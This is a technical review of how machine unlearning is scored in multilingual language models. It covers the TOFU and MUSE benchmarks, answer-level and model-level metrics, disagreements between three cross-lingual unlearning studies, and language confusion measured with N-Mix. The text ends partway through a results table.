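# Evaluation metrics for machine unlearning in multilingual language models

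## What unlearning is and how it is scored in English

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information but keeps its other abilities. For large language models, this usually means a short extra round of training aimed at particular facts or documents. Researchers used English data, with English questions and answers, to develop most of the metrics for whether unlearning worked, but people use these models in dozens of languages.

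People want models to unlearn things for several reasons. Bronec and Helcl (2026) point out in *Thesis Proposal* that language models, which learn from text scraped off the web, can reproduce phone numbers, social security numbers and people's whereabouts. Someone who finds their own details in a chatbot's answers may have a legal right to have them deleted. Copyright holders object when a model recites their books word for word. Hardly anyone should have some kinds of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Bronec and Helcl suspect that training a model to refuse may suit weapons knowledge better than removal, because a capable model can work out much of it from ordinary biology and chemistry, which nobody wants to remove.

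The surest way to make a model unlearn material is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch, so that the new model never sees it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call this exact unlearning and consider it too expensive to be practical, especially when removal requests keep arriving. Retraining is still the standard for judging cheaper, approximate methods, which succeed to the extent that the resulting model behaves like a retrained one.

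### The standard experiment

Nobody retrains a commercial model just to check an unlearning method, so researchers run the comparison on a smaller scale. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced the setup that later work followed in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with birthplaces, parents' professions and prizes, and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because these people don't exist, a model can learn the facts about them only from the 4,000 question-answer pairs. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on the whole collection (fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen body of text). This raised the score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, from 0.36 to 0.98 on a measure of overlap with the right answers.

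The experimenters then split the 200 authors into two sets. The forget set holds the 2, 10 or 20 authors whose information the model should lose. The retain set holds the remaining authors, whom the model should keep, and is used to detect unwanted damage. An unlearning method starts from the fully fine-tuned model and tries to remove the forget set. Separately, the experimenters fine-tune the original model on the retain set alone. This retain-only model (some papers write "retrain" or "oracle") shows how a model behaves when it has never learned the forget set, and at this scale it takes little compute to train. Ideally, the unlearned model would be indistinguishable from the retain-only model.

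*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field. TOFU differs from real unlearning requests because the model learns its invented facts in a few passes of fine-tuning, whereas real facts may appear in many documents across the original training data. MUSE is somewhat closer to real requests because its forget sets are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, though the model also learns these texts by fine-tuning.

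MUSE also shows that unlearning should not aim for a score of zero on questions about the forgotten text. Its retain-only model, which had never seen the forgotten news articles, scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about them, compared with 63.9 for the model that had seen them. A model can guess part of an answer, and another part often repeats the wording of the question.

### Five methods

Five unlearning methods appear often in the literature. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) write all five in a common notation in *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework that collects unlearning methods and metrics.

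Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on its training data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. It has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. On MUSE's news articles, gradient ascent reduced the question-answering score to zero on both the forget set and the retain set.

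Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while also lowering the loss on examples from the retain set, so it minimises −L(forget) + L(retain).

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, comes from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which presents it as a drop-in fix for gradient ascent. Preference training normally shows a model pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO uses only the worse half of the pair and puts the forget-set answer there. Its loss for one item works out as

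(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ the probability before unlearning, and β a constant that controls how far the model may drift. As p approaches zero this loss approaches zero too and can fall no further. Gradient ascent minimises log p, which falls without limit. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits NPO's greater stability to that lower bound.

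SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, drops the comparison with the original model. It uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit) and adds a fixed margin.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations at a chosen layer towards a random vector for forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values for retain-set text.

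### Scoring a single answer

One of TOFU's questions concerns the genre in which an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, predominantly writes. The reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Suppose that a model, after unlearning, produces the same sentence with "Romance" at the end. It has the fact wrong. (This reply and the probabilities below are made up for illustration, and each word counts as one token.)

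Exact match, at its strictest, gives 1 for an answer identical to the reference and 0 for anything else, so the reply gets 0. Dorna and colleagues use a token-by-token version, exact memorization. They give the model the question plus the correct answer up to some point, check whether its top guess for the next token is the correct one, and repeat this for every position:

exact memorization = correct top guesses / number of tokens in the reference

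The model makes its mistake at "Historical". Given that word, it very likely continues with "Fiction", and its score is then 9/10.

ROUGE-L recall takes the longest run of words that occurs in the same order in both answers, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference:

ROUGE-L recall = longest common subsequence / number of words in the reference

In this example, the score is 8/10, or 0.8, even though the answer contains nothing of the secret. Dorna and colleagues warn that a model can score well this way, by matching the parts of an answer that have nothing to do with the fact.

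The length-normalised answer probability looks past the text that the model happens to produce and reads off how likely it finds the reference answer a, given the question q:

P(a|q)^(1/n), with n the number of tokens in a

Multiplying many probabilities makes every long answer look improbable, so the metric takes the n-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean per token. Suppose the model gave every word of the sentence a probability of 0.9, except "Historical", which it gave 0.95 before unlearning and 0.05 after. The score drops by only about a quarter, from 0.90 to 0.67, even though "Historical" is the one word that carries the fact.

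TOFU's truth ratio tries to isolate the fact from the phrasing. It sets a paraphrase of the right answer, ã, against several false answers built on the same template ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance"):

R = mean over the false answers â of P(â|q)^(1/n) / P(ã|q)^(1/n), with n the length of the answer in question

R uses a paraphrase because the model trained on the original wording and may give it a high probability for that reason alone. If the paraphrase gets 0.60 and the false answers average 0.15, R is 0.25 and the model clearly favours the truth. If unlearning brings these to 0.35 and 0.28, R is 0.8 and the preference has nearly gone. Comparing papers requires checking the definition, because Dorna and colleagues changed the ratio to measure knowledge, dividing the probability of the truth by the sum of the probabilities of truth and falsehood. On that scale, the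 model that still favours the truth scores 0.60/0.75, which is also 0.8, so the same score can indicate that a model has nearly forgotten a fact or that it remembers it well.

### Comparing whole models

All of these metrics score one model at a time. Forget quality compares two. Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio for every forget-set question with the unlearned model and again with the retain-only model, which gives two distributions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves,

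D = max |F_unlearned(x) − F_retain-only(x)|

and converts it into a p-value: roughly, how often a gap that large would appear if both sets of numbers came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this p-value. High is good, and 0.05 is the customary line. The fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, before any unlearning, got about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest forget set. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried crossed 0.05 on the smallest one.

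A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap between the models. For a gap D and N questions per model, the formula in the TOFU appendix gives p ≈ 2·exp(−D²N). A gap of 0.2 therefore gives a p-value of 0.40 on a forget set of two authors (40 questions), which passes the test, and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ on one of twenty authors (400 questions), which fails. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference.

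A worse problem, which Maini and colleagues acknowledge, is that a broken model can earn an excellent forget quality. If it gives tiny and similar probabilities to true and false answers, its truth ratios can match those of the retain-only model. One of their unlearned models answered a question about an author's plans with half a sentence followed by "running running running".

That is why TOFU pairs forget quality with model utility. It takes three measures (answer probability, ROUGE-L and the truth ratio, rescaled so that higher is better) on three bodies of questions: the retain set, real authors, and general world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results:

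model utility = 9 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₉)

A single low score lowers the harmonic mean more than the ordinary average. With eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is 0.45.

A membership inference attack tries to determine only whether a record was in the training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on patient files, where membership alone would link a person to a disease. Models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on, so the attacker ranks forget-set items and comparable unseen items by loss. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random forget-set item has a lower loss than a random unseen one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two forget-set items have losses of 1.0 and 2.0, and two unseen items have losses of 1.5 and 3.0. The forget-set item has the lower loss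 in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

### Too little and too much

Unlearning can remove too much information as well as too little, and membership inference can detect both. If it removes too little, the model's loss on the forget set stays lower than its loss on text it was never trained on. If it removes too much, the loss on the forget set rises above that level, and an attacker can identify the items by their unusually high loss. A model trained only on the retain set treats the forget set like any other unseen text.

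Lee and colleagues express this as a percentage called PrivLeak:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retain-only model) / AUC of the retain-only model

They reverse the direction of the AUC, so a value near 0 means that the forget set is still recognizable as training data. On the news articles, the model had a PrivLeak of −99.8% before unlearning. Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set barely changed this, reaching −96.1%. Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, which is in effect gradient difference, overshot to +108.1%. Text overlap can also reveal overshooting. On TOFU, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported ROUGE scores far below the retain-only model's for several methods, and took this as a sign that their answers were mostly nonsense.

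The method that ranks first can depend on how much weight a benchmark gives to overshooting. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU with a small Llama model. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, utility and privacy, with privacy measured as closeness to the retain-only model under four membership-inference attacks. They ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of all three scores, and then again without the privacy score.

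| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Rank of 8 with privacy | Rank of 8 without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | – |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 4 (tied) | 4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 |

Gradient difference ranks last when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. It ranks first because the score without privacy gives it credit for forgetting three times as much as a model that never learned the facts. The ranking with privacy seems sounder, but it requires a retain-only model, which a company that has to remove data from a real product doesn't have.

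Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models with the forget-set facts and 30 without, varying the data format and training settings, and measured how well each metric separated the two groups, again as an AUC. Their version of the truth ratio scored 0.95, exact memorization 0.90, plain answer probability 0.82 and ROUGE 0.79. Extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest, scored 0.92 and ranked first overall once they also counted how robust each metric was to retraining or compressing the models. This is probably the most careful check on unlearning metrics so far, but it used only one benchmark and one small model. Bronec and Helcl add that it has been limited to English.

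### From one score to a table

Up to four languages can matter when a multilingual model unlearns a fact: the language in which the model learned it, the language of the unlearning training (the source language), the language of the question (the evaluation language), and the language of the model's reply (the answer language). In English-only experiments all four are English, so there is no need to distinguish them.

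Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, picture the data as a grid with a row for each fact and a column for each language, and count each row as one piece of knowledge. A model may fail to answer in one language but answer correctly in another, so scoring each language separately can overstate how much it has forgotten. Languages that don't appear in the training may also matter. Hwang and colleagues taught their models invented profiles in eight languages, unlearned some of them in the same eight, and held out Afrikaans and Spanish for testing only.

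Even when only the source and evaluation languages vary, the results require a table instead of a single score. The numbers below are invented and give the percentage of forget-set questions that a model answers correctly after it has learned the facts in all three languages.

| Source language of the unlearning | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish | Asked in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 90 | 86 | 78 |
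| English | 12 | 31 | 64 |
| Spanish | 35 | 13 | 62 |
| Hindi | 70 | 66 | 1 |
| Retain-only model | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Suppose a developer accepts any result within five points of the retain-only model in the same column. Unlearning in English passes when the questions are in English (12 against 10) but fails badly when they are in Hindi (64 against 8), so a developer who tests only in English would miss the failure. The row average, 36, suggests a problem but doesn't show which language it is in, while the worst-language score, 64, does. The fall from 86 to 31 in Spanish is due to cross-lingual transfer, the degree to which unlearning in one language lowers access to the same information in another, but the transfer is insufficient. Unlearning in Hindi causes too much forgetting in Hindi and far too little in the other languages.

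The table fixes two of the four languages, the language of learning and the language of the answer. If these vary too, a set of three languages gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations for one metric and one method, and a set of ten gives 10,000. The answer language is easy to overlook, but a model that replies in English to a question in Hindi (researchers call this language confusion) can get the fact right and still score close to zero against a Hindi reference answer.

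## Translating the TOFU benchmark: why similar tests gave different verdicts

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, concluded that existing unlearning methods lacked transfer from one language to others, and proposed a method of their own. Two years later, three groups tested transfer on translated versions of TOFU and reached different conclusions. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, concluded that unlearning stays mostly within the source language. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, concluded that most methods fail outside the source language but that one, their own, succeeds. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found that transfer was highly variable, and strongest between languages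 that share a family and a script.

All three groups began with TOFU's 200 invented authors, but they agreed on little else.

| | Farashah and colleagues | Lizzo and Heck | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew, Indonesian | English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi, Chinese | English, German, Russian, Turkish, Chinese |
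| Models | Aya-Expanse 8B | Llama 2, 3 and 4, Mistral, Mixtral, Magistral, Aya-23 | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Languages in which the models learned the facts | All ten | Not clearly stated | One, several or all five |
| Authors to forget | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Methods | Gradient difference, with and without a drift penalty; NPO | Gradient ascent, with and without a drift penalty; gradient difference; preference optimisation; NPO; FLAT; UNLEARN | DPO, gradient ascent, NPO |
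| Metric | Answer probability, truth ratio | Forget quality | Entailment score |
| Pass threshold | None | p above 0.1 | None |

The drift penalty penalises the model for departing from the original model on text it should keep. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training that uses pairs of answers. Here it trains the model to prefer some version of "I don't know" to the true answer.

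### What each group found

Farashah and colleagues taught their model the facts in all ten languages, so there was knowledge in each language for unlearning to remove. They also trained a retain-only model. The table shows the average answer probability on the forget set after unlearning in English, for seven of the ten languages.

| Asked in | Before unlearning | Retain-only | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with drift penalty | NPO |
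|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Their conclusion that the effects stay in the source language fits the Hindi row and the NPO column. It doesn't fit the French result under gradient difference with the drift penalty, where the value of 0.13 is almost the same as the retain-only value. Unlearning in Indonesian with the same method lowered the values for both English and French to 0.06, below the value for a model that had never learned the facts.

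Farashah and colleagues also describe the transfer as largely independent of the method, because the results of the three methods correlate at 0.77 to 0.92 across language pairs. The correlations show that the same pairs tend to rank high under each method, but they don't measure the size of the effects, which differ a lot. Averaged over the nine languages other than English, answer probability fell from 0.93 to 0.42 under gradient difference with the drift penalty, but only to 0.79 under NPO. Part of the reason is that NPO unlearned less in English itself, leaving answer probability there at 0.25, well above the retain-only model's 0.09.

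As for which languages transfer to which, syntactic distance was the best predictor they found, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40. That accounts for roughly an eighth to a sixth of the variation. (When they targeted stereotypes instead of facts, unlearning in English reached all ten languages.)

Lizzo and Heck compared their own method, UNLEARN, with six existing ones. UNLEARN finds the directions in which training on the forget set moves the model's weights, separates out whatever overlaps with other tasks, and removes the rest from the weights by projection. When Llama 3 was unlearned in English and questioned in Spanish, UNLEARN got a forget quality of 0.197, which passes. FLAT, which trains on the forget set alone, came second with 1.7 × 10⁻¹².

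UNLEARN still failed on half the pairs of different languages on Llama 3. All six pairs among English, Spanish and Italian passed, and all six that involved Hindi failed (English to Hindi scored 0.04, Hindi to English 0.002). Hindi written in Latin letters passed after unlearning in English. Lizzo and Heck call the method's cross-lingual forgetting reliable, but these results support that for three European languages at most, and on Mixtral even the Spanish to Italian pair failed.

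The paper is unclear on two points that affect how to read these numbers. First, it describes forget quality as a comparison with the "original model", but the comparison must be with a model that lacks the facts, as in TOFU. A model compared with itself would get a p-value of 1, whereas these models score close to zero before unlearning. Second, the paper does not state plainly which languages the models learned the facts in. The near-zero starting scores suggest that they learned them in every language tested, since a model that had never learned the facts in Spanish would already resemble the comparison model in Spanish.

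Xiang and colleagues scored answers by meaning. They gave the model's answer x and the reference y to a second model, which had learned to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. With E, C and N for the probabilities of these three outcomes, the score is

S = (E(x,y) + E(y,x))/2 · (1 − C(x,y)) · (1 − N(x,y))

If the answer entails the reference with probability 0.90 and the reference entails the answer with probability 0.80, while contradiction has probability 0.02 and neutral 0.08, the score is 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.92, or about 0.77. A refusal should score near zero. They report averages out of 100. For their main experiments, they repeated the unlearning with five random choices of authors, which the other two groups don't appear to have done.

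In their main experiment, Qwen learned the facts in one language only. When that language was Turkish, unlearning in English cut the Turkish score from 99 to 44. When it was German, unlearning in English cut the German score from 90 to 49. When it was Chinese, unlearning in any of the other four languages didn't lower the Chinese score. The Turkish result is odd because that model could barely answer in English before unlearning, scoring only 11. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the model represents the facts in a form its languages share, even if it can't express them in all of those languages.

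### Where the disagreement comes from

The experiment that does most to reconcile the three papers is in an appendix to Xiang and colleagues' paper. They taught their models the facts in several languages at once, then made the models unlearn them. Each cell in the next table gives the score before and after unlearning in English with DPO. The Gemma figures come from a single run.

| Asked in | Qwen, taught in English | Qwen, taught in all five | Gemma, taught in English | Gemma, taught in all five |
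|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 → 3 | 95 → 7 | 97 → 3 | 92 → 0 |
| German | 11 → 4 | 95 → 50 | 86 → 13 | 97 → 27 |
| Turkish | 10 → 6 | 92 → 43 | 31 → 2 | 82 → 6 |
| Russian | 15 → 6 | 97 → 78 | 47 → 7 | 97 → 58 |
| Chinese | 14 → 10 | 100 → 92 | 12 → 8 | 90 → 79 |

No language scores above 10 in the first column after unlearning in English, but this is mostly because Qwen never learned to give these answers in the other languages. The final scores alone therefore don't show that unlearning worked everywhere. In the second column, with the same model, method and source language, the score in Chinese is still 92. Looking only at the size of the drop can lead to the opposite mistake. German drops by just 7 points in the first column, which suggests almost no transfer, but by 45 in the second.

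So whether an experiment appears to show transfer can depend on the languages in which the model learned the facts, and on the choice of model. After learning the facts in English alone, Gemma scored 86 in German and Qwen only 11. Unlearning in English then lowered Gemma's German score by 73 points, whereas Qwen's could not have fallen by more than 11.

The second column is also the best place to look for the influence of language family and script, because every language starts high. German, which shares both with English, lost 45 points. Turkish, which shares only the script, lost 49, Russian, which shares only the family, lost 19, and Chinese, which shares neither, lost 8. Script seems to matter more than family here, although the 95% confidence intervals are about 10 points either way for Turkish and Russian. The other two papers' results point broadly the same way, so the three papers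 agree more in their measurements than in their headline conclusions. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, unlearning in English most strongly affected French and Indonesian, both written in Latin script, though Korean came close behind, which neither script nor family explains. In Lizzo and Heck's tests, Spanish and Italian passed, but Hindi, a distant relative of English written in another script, did not.

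They also agree that unlearning in several languages at once helps with the languages left out. On Llama 4, Lizzo and Heck measured a forget quality in Hindi of 0.085 after unlearning in English and 0.123 after unlearning in all the other languages. In the Qwen model that had learned the facts in five languages, unlearning in English alone lowered the Chinese score only from 100 to 92. Unlearning in English, German and Russian together lowered it to 32, which is much better but still incomplete.

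The studies also differ in how forcefully they unlearned and in the method they used, and the effects of these differences are harder to separate. Both groups ran five passes over the data, but Farashah and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high as Xiang and colleagues did. When Xiang and colleagues taught facts in Chinese and unlearned them in Russian, the Chinese score did not change under DPO, rose by 2 points under NPO and fell by 54 under gradient ascent. These were single runs that all started from the same scores. Xiang and colleagues regard the patterns across methods as broadly consistent, which is fair for unlearning in English but not for this language pair. Gradient ascent may simply have damaged more of the model.

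The papers also disagree on the direction in which unlearning transfers better. Lizzo and Heck, like Xiang and colleagues, found that unlearning transfers better from English to other languages than the other way around, and attribute this to how much English the models saw in training. Farashah and colleagues found the reverse for some pairs. Under gradient difference with the drift penalty, unlearning in Russian left 20% of the original probability in English, while unlearning in English left 38% in Russian. Nobody has repeated one group's training recipe on another group's languages, so it is hard to tell whether the languages or the recipes explain the disagreement.

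### Forget quality outside English

Some of the disagreement comes from the metric. Of the three groups, only Lizzo and Heck gave pass-or-fail verdicts, and they did so with a p-value, which falls as the number of questions grows. In their tests of Llama 3 before any unlearning, the English forget quality was 0.0013 with 2 authors in the forget set, 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 10, and 2 × 10⁻²¹ with 20. Lizzo and Heck take the general fall in scores as a sign that larger forget sets are harder to unlearn, but the scores also fell for this model, which hadn't unlearned anything.

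Solving TOFU's formula for the gap between the two distributions gives

D = √(ln(2/p) / N)

where N is the number of questions. By this formula, the gap was 0.43 for 2 authors (40 questions) and 0.35 for 20 authors (400 questions). It shrank a little while the p-value fell by eighteen orders of magnitude.

After UNLEARN in English, Spanish passed with a p-value of 0.197 and Hindi failed with 0.04. Under the same conversion to D, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.08 for Spanish and from 0.31 to 0.10 for Hindi, so unlearning closed about 70% of it in each language. These figures are rough, partly because the paper's tables disagree about some of the values before unlearning. If Lizzo and Heck had used a forget set of two authors, as the other two groups did, a gap of 0.10 would have given a p-value of nearly 1, and Hindi would have passed easily.

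The verdicts also depend on the threshold. Lizzo and Heck set it at a p-value of 0.1, but at the customary 0.05, FLAT would pass in English on Llama 3 (0.084), and so would UNLEARN from English to Hindi on Llama 4 (0.085). They call a p-value above 0.1 statistically significant forgetting, although a statistically significant result in this test is a failure.

A low forget quality also doesn't distinguish a model that has forgotten nothing from one that unlearning has ruined. The gap D is an absolute value, so a model fails if it is too far from the retain-only model in either direction. Llama 3's p-value in English was 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ before unlearning, when it still knew everything it was meant to forget, and 1.4 × 10⁻²² after gradient ascent, when its model utility was zero.

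This undermines part of the case that most methods fail to transfer. After Llama 3 had unlearned in English with gradient difference, its forget quality in Spanish was 4 × 10⁻²², but its utility there had dropped from 0.59 to 0.05. The model failed in Spanish, but not necessarily because it retained the knowledge. FLAT is a clearer example of knowledge that survived, because it kept a Spanish utility of 0.42 and its gap in Spanish barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.26.

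A ruined model can also pass the forget-quality test, as Maini and colleagues warned. NPO got a p-value of 0.63 in English when forgetting 10 authors, but the model lost almost two thirds of its utility. TOFU's utility score therefore has to be measured in the same language as forget quality.

The forget quality test is least informative in languages where the model never knew much. If a model learned the facts only in English and can hardly produce them in Turkish, it may already resemble the retain-only model in Turkish and pass the test before any unlearning. Farashah and colleagues don't compute forget quality, but their truth ratios suggest this problem. In English, the average was 0.48 before unlearning and 0.67 for the retain-only model. In Hindi, the averages were 0.73 and 0.81, a gap less than half as large, even though the model gave the right Hindi answers a probability of 0.98.

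However, a model with poor general ability in a language may still have a lot to forget in it. In Lizzo and Heck's Spanish tests, Llama 2 had a model utility of only 0.05, yet its forget quality before unlearning was 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so it differed sharply from a model without the facts. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had memorised Spanish sentences without being able to do much else in Spanish. Only a measurement before unlearning can show whether a model has much to forget.

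### A baseline for every language

Suppose a model has unlearned some facts in English and has the following average scores, out of 100, in three other languages. The numbers are invented.

| Asked in | Before | After | Retain-only | Points lost | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 90 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 88% |
| Hindi | 18 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Turkish | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 100% |

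Judged by the scores after unlearning, Hindi looks slightly better than French, though unlearning removed nothing in Hindi and most of what there was in French. The last column corrects for this by dividing the points lost by the points that could be lost:

share removed = (before − after) / (before − retain-only)

The Turkish row shows a limit of the correction. Its perfect result is based on a gap of only two points between the score before unlearning and the retain-only score, which is less than one question is worth in a forget set of 40. When the gap is this small, the sensible entry is "too little knowledge to test". To get a meaningful result for Turkish, a developer has to teach the model the facts in Turkish first.

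Farashah and colleagues publish all three scores, so the share removed can be calculated from their data. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, it was 84% in French and 18% in Hindi. The share rises above 100% when a method removes too much, whereas forget quality doesn't distinguish too much forgetting from too little. When they unlearned in Hindi with the same method, the probability of the right Hindi answers fell from 0.98 to 0.04. The retain-only model gives those answers a probability of 0.31, which may be so high because of how the model splits Hindi words into tokens, so the share removed is 140%. NPO left the probability at 0.56, a share of 63%, so in Hindi gradient difference removed too much and NPO too little. Using a target of 0.1, which suits most of the other languages, would have put the shares for both methods off by a wide margin.

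## When the model answers in another language

Most of the scores so far compare a model's reply with a reference answer in the language of the question, so they work only if the model replies in that language. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind *Knowledge Beyond Language*, reports a case where the model replied in a different language.

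The researchers invented 40 people and gave each a gender, birthday, job, country of birth, religion, level of education and hobby. For each person, they wrote one question about each attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, which made 1,400 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned Alibaba's multilingual model Qwen2-7B until it reproduced nearly every answer word for word. Then they had it unlearn some of the people, using only the English questions and answers.

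The table shows the results for unlearning with gradient difference. For the "judged right" columns, a ChatGPT model compared each reply with the reference and marked it right if it contained the same information, in any language. N-Mix, explained below, runs from 0 (the reply is in the language of the question) to 100 (it is in another language).

| Asked in | Forget set, ROUGE-L | Forget set, judged right | Retain set, ROUGE-L | Retain set, judged right | N-Mix |
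|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0 |
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 96 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 100 |

After unlearning in English, the model started answering in Chinese, even when asked in another language. Under ROUGE-L and exact match, which give almost the same figures, it therefore appeared to have lost both the forget set and the retained facts in four languages. Asked in German about the education of Melanie Ball, whom it was meant to forget, it correctly replied in Chinese that this person graduated from high school. Judged by meaning, it still answered 36% to 64% of the forget-set questions, depending on the language, and at least 90% of the retain-set questions.

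The ROUGE scores are exactly zero partly because the answers begin with "This person" instead of a name, so a Chinese reply shares no words with a German reference. In TOFU, where most answers repeat the author's name, a reply in the wrong language could still score a few points.

Scores on the retain set also collapsed, so a developer who checked them would have noticed that something was wrong. But they would probably have wrongly concluded that the model was broken and discarded it. The low retain scores are still partly fair, since a Korean speaker may have no use for an answer in Chinese.

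### The N-Mix score

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named language confusion in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. They found it in ordinary use, without any unlearning, and distinguished replies entirely in the wrong language from those with only stray lines or words in it.

Hwang and colleagues designed N-Mix to cover all of these. It cuts a reply into every run of n consecutive words, passes each fragment to a language detector, and counts the fragments that aren't in the language of the question:

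N-Mix(n) = 100 × fragments in another language / all fragments of length n

The final score is the average for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Shorter fragments give the detector too little to go on. (The paper doesn't say how it splits Chinese, which has no spaces between words.)

*μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, includes a real reply to try this on. A model answered an English question about an invented person with "Terrance Costa's morning ritual es Ver la salida del sol." The first four words are English and the last six are Spanish. Suppose the detector goes by the majority of the words and treats an even split as English.

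| n | Fragments | Fragments in Spanish | N-Mix(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 57.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 66.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 60.0 |

The average is 61.6, close to the 60% of words that are Spanish. An older measure, the word precision rate, is the share of words in the right language, here 40%. A related measure, the language precision rate, is the share of sentences with at least 90% of their words in the right language, here zero. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), which uses both, warns that rule-based measures can't distinguish real confusion from numerals, names and common loanwords. N-Mix relies on a detector and has the same weakness, which may be why correct replies sometimes score slightly above zero.

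The fine resolution of N-Mix hardly mattered for Qwen2. The model's scores are all multiples of 1/280, and each language has 280 questions, so each reply seems to have been either entirely in the wrong language or entirely in the right one. The Korean score of 95.71, for example, corresponds to 268 replies in another language and 12 in Korean.

Averages over languages can be misleading. Qwen2's average N-Mix was 79.14, and a model that answered every question in Chinese would score 80, because its replies to Chinese questions would count as correct. Chinese scores 0 in the table above only because the model switched to it.

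### The right language and the right answer

N-Mix does not measure whether a reply is true. The next table shows four replies to English questions. The first two come from Llama 3.1, another model that Hwang and colleagues tested, and the third comes from *μ²-Bench*. The fourth is invented.

| Question about | Reference | Reply | N-Mix | ROUGE-L | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Ashley's job | pilot | Spanish sentence with "accountant" | 100 | 0 | no |
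| Susan Ashley's birthplace | Mexico | Spanish sentence with "Mexico" | 100 | 0 | yes |
| Terrance Costa's biggest fear | wolves | English sentence ending in "lobos" (wolves) | 0 | 0.88 | yes |
| Terrance Costa's biggest fear | wolves | English sentence ending in "heights" | 0 | 0.88 | no |

Within each pair, the right and wrong answers have the same N-Mix and ROUGE-L scores, so the two metrics can't separate them even together. (The N-Mix values again assume that the detector goes by the majority of the words.) The third reply may be the most dangerous in practice. It reveals the secret in a single foreign word, but its N-Mix score is perfect and exact match counts the fact as forgotten.

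Only a test of meaning distinguishes the rows. N-Mix is still useful alongside it, because a high N-Mix score is a reason to distrust a low ROUGE score. N-Mix also detects when the model answers in the wrong language, a defect that a judge of meaning would miss if instructed to ignore the language.

The Korean results show how closely ROUGE can follow the language of the replies. Hwang and colleagues varied α, the weight on the forgetting part of the loss, and these are the scores for the retained facts:

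| α | N-Mix | ROUGE-L, retain set | Judged right, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 91 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 94 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
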